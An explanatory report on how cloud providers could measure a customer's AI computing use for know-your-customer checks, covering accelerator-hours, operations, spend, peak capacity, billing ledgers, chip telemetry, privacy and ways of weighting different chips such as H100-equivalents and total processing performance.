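# Measuring how much computing power a cloud customer uses

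## What is being measured, and why

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often rent computing power, by the chip, the server or the building, from companies called providers. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that providers find out who owns their largest AI customers, ask what the computing is for, keep records and, in some cases, report to a government. These proposals take their name and much of their method from the Know Your Customer (KYC) checks that banks have long run.

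Checking everyone this closely would cost a great deal and find little, so the proposals call for closer checks on larger customers. A customer that passes a stated size enters a higher due diligence tier, where the provider has to learn more about it. Size could plausibly be measured in four ways: the hours for which the customer held chips, the calculations those chips performed, the money it spent, and the most computing capacity it held at any one time. All four measures are based on the same rentals, but they can rank two customers in opposite order.

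### Why volume matters at all

Nearly all large AI work runs on accelerators, chips built for this work, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Developers use them mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from a large body of data, which can occupy a whole cluster of chips for months. In inference, the finished model answers questions or makes predictions, and the number of chips needed depends on how many people are using it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) also list design experiments before training and fine-tuning after it, but they single out training as the practical stage to watch because it demands so much computation in one place. Training a leading model in 2024 took tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, estimates that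 the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020.

A customer that rents a few dozen chips is therefore not training such a model, at least not with that provider. High volume is much weaker evidence that a customer is training one, since a customer with ten thousand chips may instead be serving a popular chatbot or running scientific simulations, and the bill would be similar.

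The argument also assumes that few customers are that large. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for new AI institutions, claims that the regulatory burden would be light because only a few companies are capable of the largest training runs and each starts one or two a year. That is probably right about training runs but less certain about customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip with the same rated performance as one Nvidia H100. The world total was above 15 million, according to figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Google and Meta own roughly a third of that total and divide it among their AI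 laboratories, cloud rental and other internal work. So most of the world's AI computing power is outside OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a volume threshold will catch some customers that its designers did not have in mind.

Volume is still attractive because providers already measure it for billing. Heim and colleagues concluded from providers' privacy policies and conversations with providers that they already collect the hardware a customer requested and the hours it used, and that customers would find these records very hard or impossible to alter. Governments have no comparable source. The EU's AI Act and the former US Executive Order 14110 both set thresholds in operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither came with an independent technical way to check the figure a developer reports. A provider's measurements would at least supply a second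 figure to compare with the developer's.

Some harms will escape any volume threshold. Some models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need little computation, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, concede that a determined actor might get enough for such purposes domestically or through smuggling. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less useful. Volume is a proxy for the chance that a customer is building a frontier model, so even an accurate measurement of it can misjudge that chance.

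### The 2023 proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave the fullest early version of the idea. It starts from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no rule required American providers to verify a customer's identity before granting access. Egan and Heim did not want a blanket ban, because a provider can see how much a customer is using and cut off access, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled.

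The proposed threshold is a total number of computational operations, with a suggested starting point of about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer above the threshold could afford the paperwork. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data, because it bills cloud chips by the hour, knows which chips they are, and can convert hours on a known chip into operations.

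Under this scheme, every customer would go through a light identity check. The provider would keep a running total of each customer's use, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer reached the threshold, the provider would have to complete a full check of the company's registration, its directors, its purpose in renting the chips and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. If the check was still incomplete when the customer reached the threshold, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim thought this would seldom happen, because chips were scarce, orders for thousands of them went through a sales team, and the provider would usually know about a very large customer before the first hour of use.

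The threshold is based on the training of one model, but the meter counts everything a customer does with its chips. Egan and Heim note that failed attempts and refinements can bring the computation behind a model to between two and four times what its training run used. A customer could therefore cross the threshold when its largest run had used only a quarter to a half of that amount. The customer's total should be read as Heim and colleagues describe it, as an upper bound on any single job within it. Using the total leads to too many checks, which seems better than too few for a rule whose only consequence is a closer look.

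How exact the measurement must be depends on how many customers are close to the threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below it, a few far above it, and hardly any in between. If so, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of two would still put nearly every customer in the correct tier. They based this expectation on the very large differences in scale and cost between AI projects, and had no customer data to support it. Later projections suggest that the gap will fill. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. Wherever the threshold is set, having more customers near it means that measurement errors will affect who gets checked.

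### An amount and a speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers with fractional parts. A total in FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. The two are related like distance and speed, so a slow cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month. The notations are easy to confuse, especially since some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as FLOPS.

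Avellar and Grunewald say an amount suits a limit on how much work a customer has done over a period, such as a training run, while a speed suits a cap on what the customer may have available at a given moment. The US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is closer to the second approach.

Some proposals limit both the total amount of computation and its speed, but the paired limits are less consistent than they look. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international AI agreements, tabulates these limits. The proposal it lists under Aguirre has strict limits of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Hardware running perfectly at that speed would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit on the amount. The proposal listed under Miotti has the same 10²⁷ FLOP limit but allows only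 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so reaching the limit on the amount would take more than three years. In 90 days, hardware at Miotti's speed limit could complete less than 8% of the permitted amount. A customer subject to both of Miotti's limits would therefore reach the speed limit long before the limit on the amount. The choice of unit partly determines which customers are noticed, those who do a lot of computation over time or those who could do a lot quickly.

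### Four units and how they connect

The simplest unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator assigned to a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle. Ten accelerators held for a day make 240 accelerator-hours. Operations, spend and peak concurrent capacity each add information to the record of who held which accelerators.

| Unit | Calculation | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|
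| Accelerator-hours | chips × hours, summed over chip types | how many chips the customer held, and for how long |
| Operations (FLOP) | chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilization, summed over chip types | the model of each chip and how hard it worked |
| Spend | hours × price, summed over chip types and contracts | the price of each hour |
| Peak concurrent capacity | the largest number of chips held at once, weighted by speed | the model of each chip and when the customer held it |

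In the formula for operations, peak throughput is the manufacturer's maximum FLOP/s for a chip at a stated number precision. The precision matters because the same chip handles 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Peak throughput excludes the extra speed manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip can skip zeros. Utilization is the share of that peak that a workload achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

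*Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, accounts for the models' training step by step. One trial used 8 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 900 seconds. The paper assumes a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and a utilization of 30%, so the trial used 8 × 900 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 = 4.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It also used two accelerator-hours, which would cost $10 at a hypothetical price of $5 per accelerator-hour.

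Avellar and Grunewald would have providers apply this formula to each customer and, where they cannot observe utilization, start from billed hours and assume a default value. A provider can also set utilization to 100%, which gives a ceiling estimate of the customer's operations by assuming that every chip ran at its rated maximum throughout. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes a second way to estimate the operations used to train a model, which starts from the model's parameters. Developers can use this method, but a provider does not normally see what its customers are training and has to work from the hardware.

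The formula is also useful for checking other people's figures. Heim and colleagues state that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. With that value, the formula gives about 38,000 chips, so their figure is more than 50% higher. A provider that used it as a rule of thumb would miss customers who had already passed 10²⁶ operations.

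Peak concurrent capacity, unlike the other units, depends on timing. A customer that holds 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 accelerator-hours, as does one that holds 100 of the same chips for ten days. At equal prices and utilization, they also spend the same amount of money and perform the same number of operations, but the first customer's peak is ten times the second's. Hours, money and operations are totals over time, so they can't distinguish the burst from the steady use. Peak capacity doesn't measure how long a customer kept its chips.

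### The example customer

The worked numbers are for an invented customer, an AI company that rents everything from one provider. It uses three generations of Nvidia chip: the A100, the H100 and the B200, from oldest to newest. The counting period is 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

The customer's main computing resource is a block of 4,096 H100s, reserved in advance for the full 90 days. When it needs more, it rents B200s on demand, paying the list price and starting and stopping them as it likes. It also rents A100s at spot prices, a discounted rate for spare capacity that the provider may take back at short notice.

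| Chip | Contract | Accelerator-hours | Most held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | reserved | 8,847,360 | 4,096 |
| B200 | on demand | 1,080,000 | 1,000 |
| A100 | spot | 300,000 | 600 |
| Total | | 10,227,360 | |

The H100 line is 4,096 chips times 2,160 hours, and it would be the same if half the chips had stood idle. The B200 hours are what 500 chips would accumulate if they ran continuously, although the customer at times held twice that many and at other times presumably few or none.

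This customer is very large by ordinary standards. Training the larger of the two main models in *Thomson* took about 88,000 B200-hours, less than a hundredth of this customer's 10,227,360 GPU-hours. But that total is a raw count, so an hour on an A100 adds as much to it as an hour on a B200, which is several times faster.

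## Collecting the records: invoices, reservations and telemetry

The example customer's table has three lines and a total, but the billing records behind it are much longer. The reserved H100s alone are 4,096 chips in servers of eight, which makes 512 servers, each reserved for 2,160 hours over 90 days. If the provider writes one line per server per hour, that is more than a million lines. To produce the table, the provider has to turn those lines into a usage ledger, a cleaned record of which customer held which chips, where and when. Billing data is enough for most of this. The more detailed records, from the provider's control software and the chips themselves, are useful mainly for finding out whether the chips were doing any work.

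### What the provider records

| Record | Contents | How often | Needs access inside the customer's machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing lines | account, server type, quantity, time, price category | metered by the second to the hour, then summed | no |
| Reservations | capacity held, and how much of it had servers running | hourly | no |
| Scheduler and hypervisor logs | which physical server the customer had | at each start and stop | no |
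| Chip counters | activity of the chip's processors and memory | every second by default | usually |
| Power readings | watts per chip, server or rack | depends on the equipment | for single chips, usually |
| Network traffic | bytes between servers and to the internet | depends on the equipment | only for traffic inside a server |

Providers document their billing records in some detail, because customers want to check what they are paying for. The *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes an export with up to 125 columns, including the account that ran a server, the account that pays for it, the product, the amount of usage and the rate. Customers can choose hourly, daily or monthly lines, with a separate line for each server instead of a combined total if they want one. AWS's internal records are presumably at least as detailed as this customer version,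 although Heim and colleagues note that no major provider has published exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage.

A reservation keeps capacity ready for a customer whether or not the customer uses it. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced new columns that match each server to its reservation, hour by hour, and label billing lines Reserved, Used or Unused. AWS's *Capacity reservation columns* lists a fourth label, Cancelling, for a reservation that the customer has cancelled and that has a future start date. The customer may never have held the chips on a line with this label, so the provider should check the line before counting any hours. The Linux Foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status* defines a similar column, which separates used from unused capacity, for a billing format meant to work across providers.

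The cloud provider's scheduling software picks the physical servers to meet a customer's request. If the customer is renting a virtual server, a hypervisor then starts it and keeps it separate from other customers' virtual servers. The hypervisor is a layer of software between the hardware and the customer's operating system. If a billing line leaves it unclear which chips a customer had and exactly when, the scheduler and hypervisor logs can show this. Large customers usually also run their own scheduler to divide their servers among jobs, which the provider does not normally see.

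Chip counters are much more detailed. Nvidia's GPUs count their activity in hardware, and a monitoring program, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), reads the counts. According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, it does so once a second by default and at most ten times a second. The readings include the share of time in which the chip's processors had work assigned to them, and the share of cycles in which its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were active. Each reading is an average over an interval, so tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the tensor cores were active for the whole interval or that all of them were active for a fifth of it. A processor also counts as having work while it waits for data from memory. A provider therefore needs further assumptions to convert these readings into a number of operations.

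The counter data also has gaps and errors. When an engineer uses another of Nvidia's profiling tools on the same chips, DCGM usually has to pause and returns blanks for every chip on the server. Some chips cannot read all their counters at once, and sampling those counters too fast produces false zeros. A provider that treats the blanks or false zeros as idle time will underestimate how much computing power the customer used.

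Reading the counters takes administrator rights on the machine, which the customer usually holds on a rented server. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* lists several setup steps that customers must complete before Google's monitoring agent can collect the readings. Tools for monitoring a whole fleet are ordinary commercial products. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, for example, an agent on each server streams telemetry to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia developed it with feedback from Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out GPUs, and described the planned service as opt-in, with the data center operator installing the software. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and reported that providers often already collected this kind of data to improve their services. That is probably most true of providers that also manage the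 customer's software. In an appendix table, Heim and colleagues rate chip counters as difficult to collect on bare-metal servers, where the customer controls all the software.

Power and network readings are coarser, but the provider can take many of them from outside the machine. A meter on the rack measures the power its servers draw, and the provider's own switches count the traffic between servers. Power rises sharply when a chip starts working, so it is a good way to tell whether the chip is idle. But it does not rise in proportion to performance, and the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip before using it to estimate operations. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists a running total of each chip's energy use among the data the Fleet Intelligence agent collects. That total resets whenever someone reloads the driver, so a provider that reads it only at the end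 of the period may miss most of the energy used.

Traffic between servers suggests that they are working on the same job, and the layout of the network limits which servers could be working together. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a data center, and sometimes bill for it. Both records are more useful for identifying the kind of work than for measuring how much of it was done.

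### Theoretical and empirical compute

Heim and colleagues divide estimates of a customer's computation into two kinds by the records they use. For a theoretical estimate, the provider applies the formula for operations to billing data and assumes an average utilization. For an empirical estimate, it uses hardware measurements from the chip counters if it can read them, and from power and network traffic if it can't.

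If the example customer had left half of its H100s idle for all 90 days, the theoretical estimate for that block would not change, but an empirical estimate would be about half as large as if every chip had been working.

Heim and colleagues say the theoretical figure is useful mainly as an upper limit on a customer's total. It is an upper limit only if the assumed utilization is at least as high as the real one. A provider that assumes 35% will underestimate the total for a customer that achieves 45%, and only the ceiling estimate, which assumes 100%, is certain not to be too low. Heim and colleagues also call the empirical figure an upper bound, but on the computing used by a single job, because the counters include everything that ran on the chip.

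The provider can produce the theoretical estimate for every customer from records it already keeps, which is a large practical advantage when sorting customers into tiers. Empirical measurement takes more work and more access, so it is worth doing only when a better utilization figure could move a customer across a threshold.

### Building the ledger

This invented extract from the example customer's bill covers one hour. A server-hour is one server for one hour, and every server holds eight chips. The customer has two accounts, Research and Product.

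| Line | Account | Server | Category | Server-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research | H100 | reservation: Reserved | 512 |
| 2 | Research | H100 | reservation: Used | 480 |
| 3 | Research | H100 | reservation: Unused | 32 |
| 4 | Product | B200 | on demand | 70 |
| 5 | Research | A100 | spot | 25 |
| 6 | Product | none | data transfer | none |

We can exclude line 6 because it doesn't correspond to a server. According to AWS's *Line item details*, the field that identifies a server is blank for data transfers, credits and taxes, which makes such lines easy to find.

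The provider then uses a table of its server types to convert the number of servers into a number of chips, here by multiplying by eight. Smaller rentals can be harder to count because Nvidia lets operators split some GPUs into as many as seven parts and give them to different users. The ledger should record each part as a fraction of a chip, or the provider could count the same GPU up to seven times. Split GPUs hardly affect the total for a customer with thousands of whole servers.

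Adding up lines 1 to 5 gives 1,119 server-hours, or 8,952 accelerator-hours. This is far too high, because line 1 covers the same servers as lines 2 and 3 together. AWS's *Monitoring your On-Demand capacity reservations* gives a small example of this double counting. A customer reserves ten servers for an hour and runs two. The report then has separate lines for ten reserved server-hours, two used and eight unused, which add up to twenty server-hours for ten servers. AWS sets the price on the Reserved line to zero, so someone adding up the charges will get the right total and may not notice that the hours are wrong.

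Without line 1, the extract totals 607 server-hours, or 4,856 accelerator-hours. Including the Reserved lines over the full 90 days would add 8,847,360 accelerator-hours to the customer's true total of 10,227,360, overstating it by about 87%. The Reserved lines are still worth keeping as a check, because Used and Unused should add up to Reserved in every hour, as they do here (480 + 32 = 512).

Dropping line 3 would be just as wrong. Those 32 servers were empty, but the customer held them and could have started work on them at any time. *What is AWS UnusedBox:m5.2xlarge?*, an entry in Vantage's dictionary of AWS billing codes, confirms that AWS also charges for them. An accelerator-hour counts whether the chip is busy or idle, so the 256 idle hours belong in the total. But the provider should mark them so that it can leave them out when it estimates operations.

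| Chip | Contract | Accelerator-hours with a server running | Accelerator-hours reserved but empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | reserved | 3,840 | 256 |
| B200 | on demand | 560 | none |
| A100 | spot | 200 | none |
| Total | | 4,600 | 256 |

The last column captures only one kind of idleness. If the customer starts a server and gives it nothing to do, the bill still lists the server as used, and the provider would need telemetry to detect that it is idle. This is easy to miss because AWS defines a reservation's "utilization" as the share of the reserved capacity with servers running. A reservation could therefore show 100% utilization while every chip in it was idle.

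The 25 server-hours on the A100 line could be 25 servers for the full hour, or 30 servers of which the provider took back ten halfway through. The number of chips held at once differs between the two cases, so the ledger should keep start and stop times from the scheduler's logs wherever they are available.

Each row also needs the right customer. The account that pays for chips may differ from the one that held them, because the owner of an AWS reservation can ask another account to take over the bill for its unused capacity. AWS lists these requests through *DescribeCapacityReservationBillingRequests*. If Research did this, a ledger based on who pays would assign its 256 idle hours to the other account. Recording both the owner and the payer avoids this. Accounts also move between organizations, sometimes in the middle of a month, and AWS then records the later usage under the new organization.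 The provider therefore has to link accounts to customers by date, since a list that is correct on the last day of the period can be wrong for most of the earlier days.

The last step is to check the ledger against the invoices. For each account and server type, the hours in the ledger should match the hours the provider charged for. Some differences will have ordinary causes, such as a refund after a hardware failure or a 90-day period that starts in the middle of a billing month. The provider can check the rest against the scheduler's logs. Invoices are a good check because the customer will complain if the hours are too high, and the provider loses money if they are too low. The check is much weaker when an AI developer gets its computing from its parent company because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the two may then have a reason to collude.

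### Where the records run out

The ledger works well for a customer that rents virtual servers directly from the company that owns them. Under other arrangements, different parts of the record are missing.

A bare-metal server comes without a hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for all the software on it. The provider still assigns the server, bills for the hours and runs the network, so it can count accelerator-hours as accurately as it can for virtual machines. But it loses easy access to the chip counters, and therefore most of the evidence of how hard the chips worked.

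When a customer leases a whole building, the provider may not know how many chips it holds, because the contract may specify only floor space, electrical power and dates. The provider can look up chips it owns in its inventory, but if the tenant brought its own, the provider has to estimate the number from the power. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a building that draws 14 megawatts would hold about 10,000 of them. It would hold fewer B200s, which need more power each, and a full building of half-idle chips might draw about as much power as a smaller number of busy ones. This kind of estimate can therefore show little more than that a tenant is very large.

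Resellers create a different difficulty because the provider's records, though accurate, describe the reseller rather than its customers. The provider's bill for 4,000 chips is the same whether the reseller serves one customer or several hundred. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) notes that the former Executive Order 14110 called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers. To measure how much each customer uses, the reseller would also have to keep its own ledger, with the same columns, and give the relevant totals to the provider or the regulator.

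Confidential computing keeps a customer's code and data in a protected part of the processor that the provider cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. It hardly affects invoices and reservation records, because the provider still knows which server it assigned and for how long. But the provider can get measurements that depend on looking inside the machine only if the customer shares them. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware will eventually let a customer prove a particular fact about its work, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing anything else. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in production, and researchers had explored them less for training than for auditing finished models.

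Some customers of AI services never rent a chip. They send text to a model that the provider runs and pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The provider serves many customers at once on the same chips and assigns no chip to any one of them. By the definition used here, such a customer has zero accelerator-hours, no matter how much it uses the service. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. That is reasonable for a rule about training, because querying a finished model does not train a new one. A rule meant to cover large-scale use of AI as well would miss these customers.

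The provider could attribute a share of its own chip time to a customer who buys tokens. If 800 H100s serve a model for an hour and one customer accounts for 5% of the tokens, its share is 40 accelerator-hours. This estimate is rough, partly because an output token generally takes more chip time than an input token. The provider should record these hours in a separate column, since the customer had no control over the chips and could not have used them for anything else.

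### The privacy objection

A provider can learn more about its customer's business from more detailed telemetry. Besides chip readings, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent collects each server's name, its public and private internet addresses, its software versions and the serial numbers of its GPUs. None of this is the customer's code or data, but second-by-second readings from thousands of chips could show large providers, many of which develop AI models themselves, when a company started a large training run, how long it took and how efficiently it ran. Heim and colleagues accept that collecting some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

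Another concern is that governments can demand whatever data a provider has stored. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers in particular may prefer a provider that never collected the data.

Heim and Egan argue that controls based on existing billing data involve no privacy trade-off. They are right that a volume check doesn't require looking inside the customer's machine. The provider can work out accelerator-hours and spend from the bill, and peak capacity by adding the scheduler's logs. Telemetry greatly improves only the estimate of operations, and even there the provider can start with an assumed utilization.

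There is still some trade-off, because using a bill to decide whom to investigate, or passing it to a government, is a new use of the data. Heim and colleagues themselves warn that privacy law may not allow a company to process personal data beyond the purpose for which it has a legal basis. Most of the ledger's data concerns companies rather than people, which weakens this objection, but customers may still regard the size of their computing budget as a trade secret.

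A sensible compromise would be to use billing data for every customer and request telemetry only from those whose theoretical estimate is close to a threshold. The terms of service would state what the provider collects and how long it keeps the data. If a customer refuses, the provider can use the ceiling estimate. That figure will be too high, so a customer whose chips were often idle would have a good reason to share its telemetry.

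## Putting different chips on one scale

The example customer's raw total of accelerator-hours does not reflect how fast each chip is. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s and the B200 at 2,250 trillion, both for 16-bit numbers without sparsity, so the B200 can do about seven times as much computation in an hour. A customer that replaced 1,000 A100s with 139 B200s would keep the same total rated speed while its accelerator-hours fell by 86%. If a due diligence tier began at some number of raw hours, a customer could easily stay below it by renting newer chips.

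Chip counts mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because a larger share of the chips were a faster type.

The usual remedy is to multiply the hours on each type of chip by a weight and add up the results:

weighted hours = sum over chip types of (accelerator-hours × weight)

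A chip's weight is its rating divided by the rating of a reference chip, here the H100, so the H100 has a weight of 1. The methods differ in what the rating measures.

### Peak throughput and H100-equivalents

The simplest rating is peak throughput at one fixed precision. With Nvidia's 16-bit figures, the example customer's ledger becomes:

| Chip | Peak throughput (trillion FLOP/s) | Weight | Accelerator-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
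|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 0.315 | 300,000 | 94,641 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 8,847,360 | 8,847,360 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.275 | 1,080,000 | 2,457,027 |
| Total | | | 10,227,360 | 11,399,028 |

The total rises by about 11%, to 11.4 million H100-equivalent hours. The B200s' share doubles from 11% to 22%, and the A100s' share falls to nearly zero.

The ledger has to record the exact version of each chip. The 989 figure is for the H100 that mounts on a server board. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card with a rating of about 756. If the customer's 4,096 chips were cards, they would contribute 6.8 million hours instead of 8.8 million. Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, vary less. Epoch AI notes that those in GB200 and GB300 systems, which pair the GPUs with Nvidia central processors, have a rating about 10% higher than the standalone versions.

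*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines Epoch AI's H100-equivalent as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity, relative to an H100's. One of its sample records converts 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100-equivalents, or 0.315 each, the same weight as in the table. All three of the customer's chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 (624, 1,979 and 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits), so their weights are the same at either precision.

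The choice of precision matters for chips without a faster 8-bit mode. Google's TPU v3 has a peak of 123 trillion operations per second, and You and colleagues give it a weight of 0.062. Its 16-bit weight would be twice that, 0.124, because the H100 runs half as fast at 16-bit precision. A provider should therefore say which precision it used when it reports H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI mostly uses the unit to estimate how many chips companies have sold or own. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* applies the unit to the computing that AI developers use, whoever owns the chips, which is closer to what a cloud provider wants to know about its customers.

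### Sparse ratings

Some of the speeds in Nvidia's datasheets apply only to sparse data, in which two of every four values in a block are zero. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip half of the multiplications on such data, which usually doubles the rated speed. Few large training runs have data in that form, so most customers never reach the sparse speed.

Using sparse figures for every chip usually wouldn't change the weights, because the factor of two cancels. Mixing sparse and non-sparse figures would distort them. If a provider used the sparse figure of 4,500 for the B200 but the non-sparse 989 for the H100, the B200's weight would be 4.55 and the example customer's total would rise to 13.9 million hours, which is 22% too high. The opposite mistake, using a sparse figure only for the H100, would lower the total to 10.1 million, which is less than the raw count.

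These mistakes are easy to make because one number can be a chip's speed at two different settings. For the H100, 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. Halving every sparse figure can also cause errors. The B300, the successor to the B200, has a 4-bit rating of 18,000 trillion with sparsity and 13,500 trillion without it, so halving the first figure to 9,000 trillion would understate the speed without sparsity by a third.

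### Total processing performance

US export controls avoid choosing a precision by using a score called total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The regulation gives the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count both operations in their ratings, so a provider can multiply the rating by the bit length. At 8 bits, the H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the B200 scores 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and the A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The regulation requires speeds without sparsity. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts.

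TPP dates from 2023, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote its chip controls, partly to simplify the calculations. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the previous version. The controls use more than one TPP threshold. The general threshold is 4,800, and the H100's TPP is 3.3 times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the TPP thresholds, which is correct for the lower threshold but not the general one. Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in one place or in one customer's hands.

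Multiplying by the bit length assumes that a chip runs twice as fast whenever the numbers are half as long, in which case TPP is the same at every precision. This holds for the B200, which scores 36,000 at 16 bits (2,250 × 16), at 8 bits (4,500 × 8) and at 4 bits (9,000 × 4).

TPP and 16-bit throughput give different results for the B300. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports that the B300's generation has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the previous one. Nvidia left the 16-bit rating at 2,250. The B300 therefore scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 at 16 bits and 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 at 4 bits. TPP uses the higher score, so it rates the B300 at 1.5 times the B200, although a customer training a model with 16-bit numbers would gain nothing. If the example customer had rented B300s instead of B200s for the same hours, its total would be 12.6 million H100-equivalent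 hours by TPP but still 11.4 million by 16-bit throughput.

Even in inference, where 4-bit numbers are most common, the B300 measured less than 1.5 times as fast as the B200. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of MLPerf benchmark results, compares servers with eight chips each. On DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the B300 server produced 70,326 tokens per second and the B200 server 58,582, a gain of 20%. The gain was also 20% on OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, but the B300 server was about 1% slower on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. Different companies entered some of these servers with different software, so the results don't isolate the chips' performance. They suggest, though, that TPP overstates the B300's advantage and that 16-bit throughput perhaps understates it.

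### Why FLOP/s predicts inference poorly

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 billion bytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it can read the whole model about 48 times per second and give a single user at most 48 tokens per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per parameter. At that rate, the chip does about 6.7 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its 8-bit peak.

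Engineers call this kind of calculation a roofline analysis. The attainable speed is the smaller of two limits:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, puts token generation for a few users at one or two operations per byte read from memory, while the chips need two or three hundred to keep their arithmetic units busy. In that case, doubling a chip's memory bandwidth would double its speed, but doubling its peak FLOP/s would have no effect. Training depends much more on FLOP/s because it processes a very large batch of data each time it reads the parameters. Wing also finds that arithmetic speed is growing faster than bandwidth. From the A100 to Nvidia's Rubin generation, low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth rose 11-fold.

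AI providers narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. The chip must then also hold each user's cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far, and memory capacity becomes a limit as well as memory bandwidth.

The H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100, but 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory. Any weight based on FLOP/s treats the two chips as equal. The H200 is about 9% faster in a table from AWS guidance, reprinted in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The difference may be much larger with long texts. In *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) proposed rating chips for inference by memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s. The index models an AI agent that has 262,000 tokens of context in its cache and processes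 about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. On this workload, a GB300 is worth 8 H200s. According to Nexithon Technologies, the same index rates a GB300 as worth about 25 H100s, which would make an H200 worth about three H100s.

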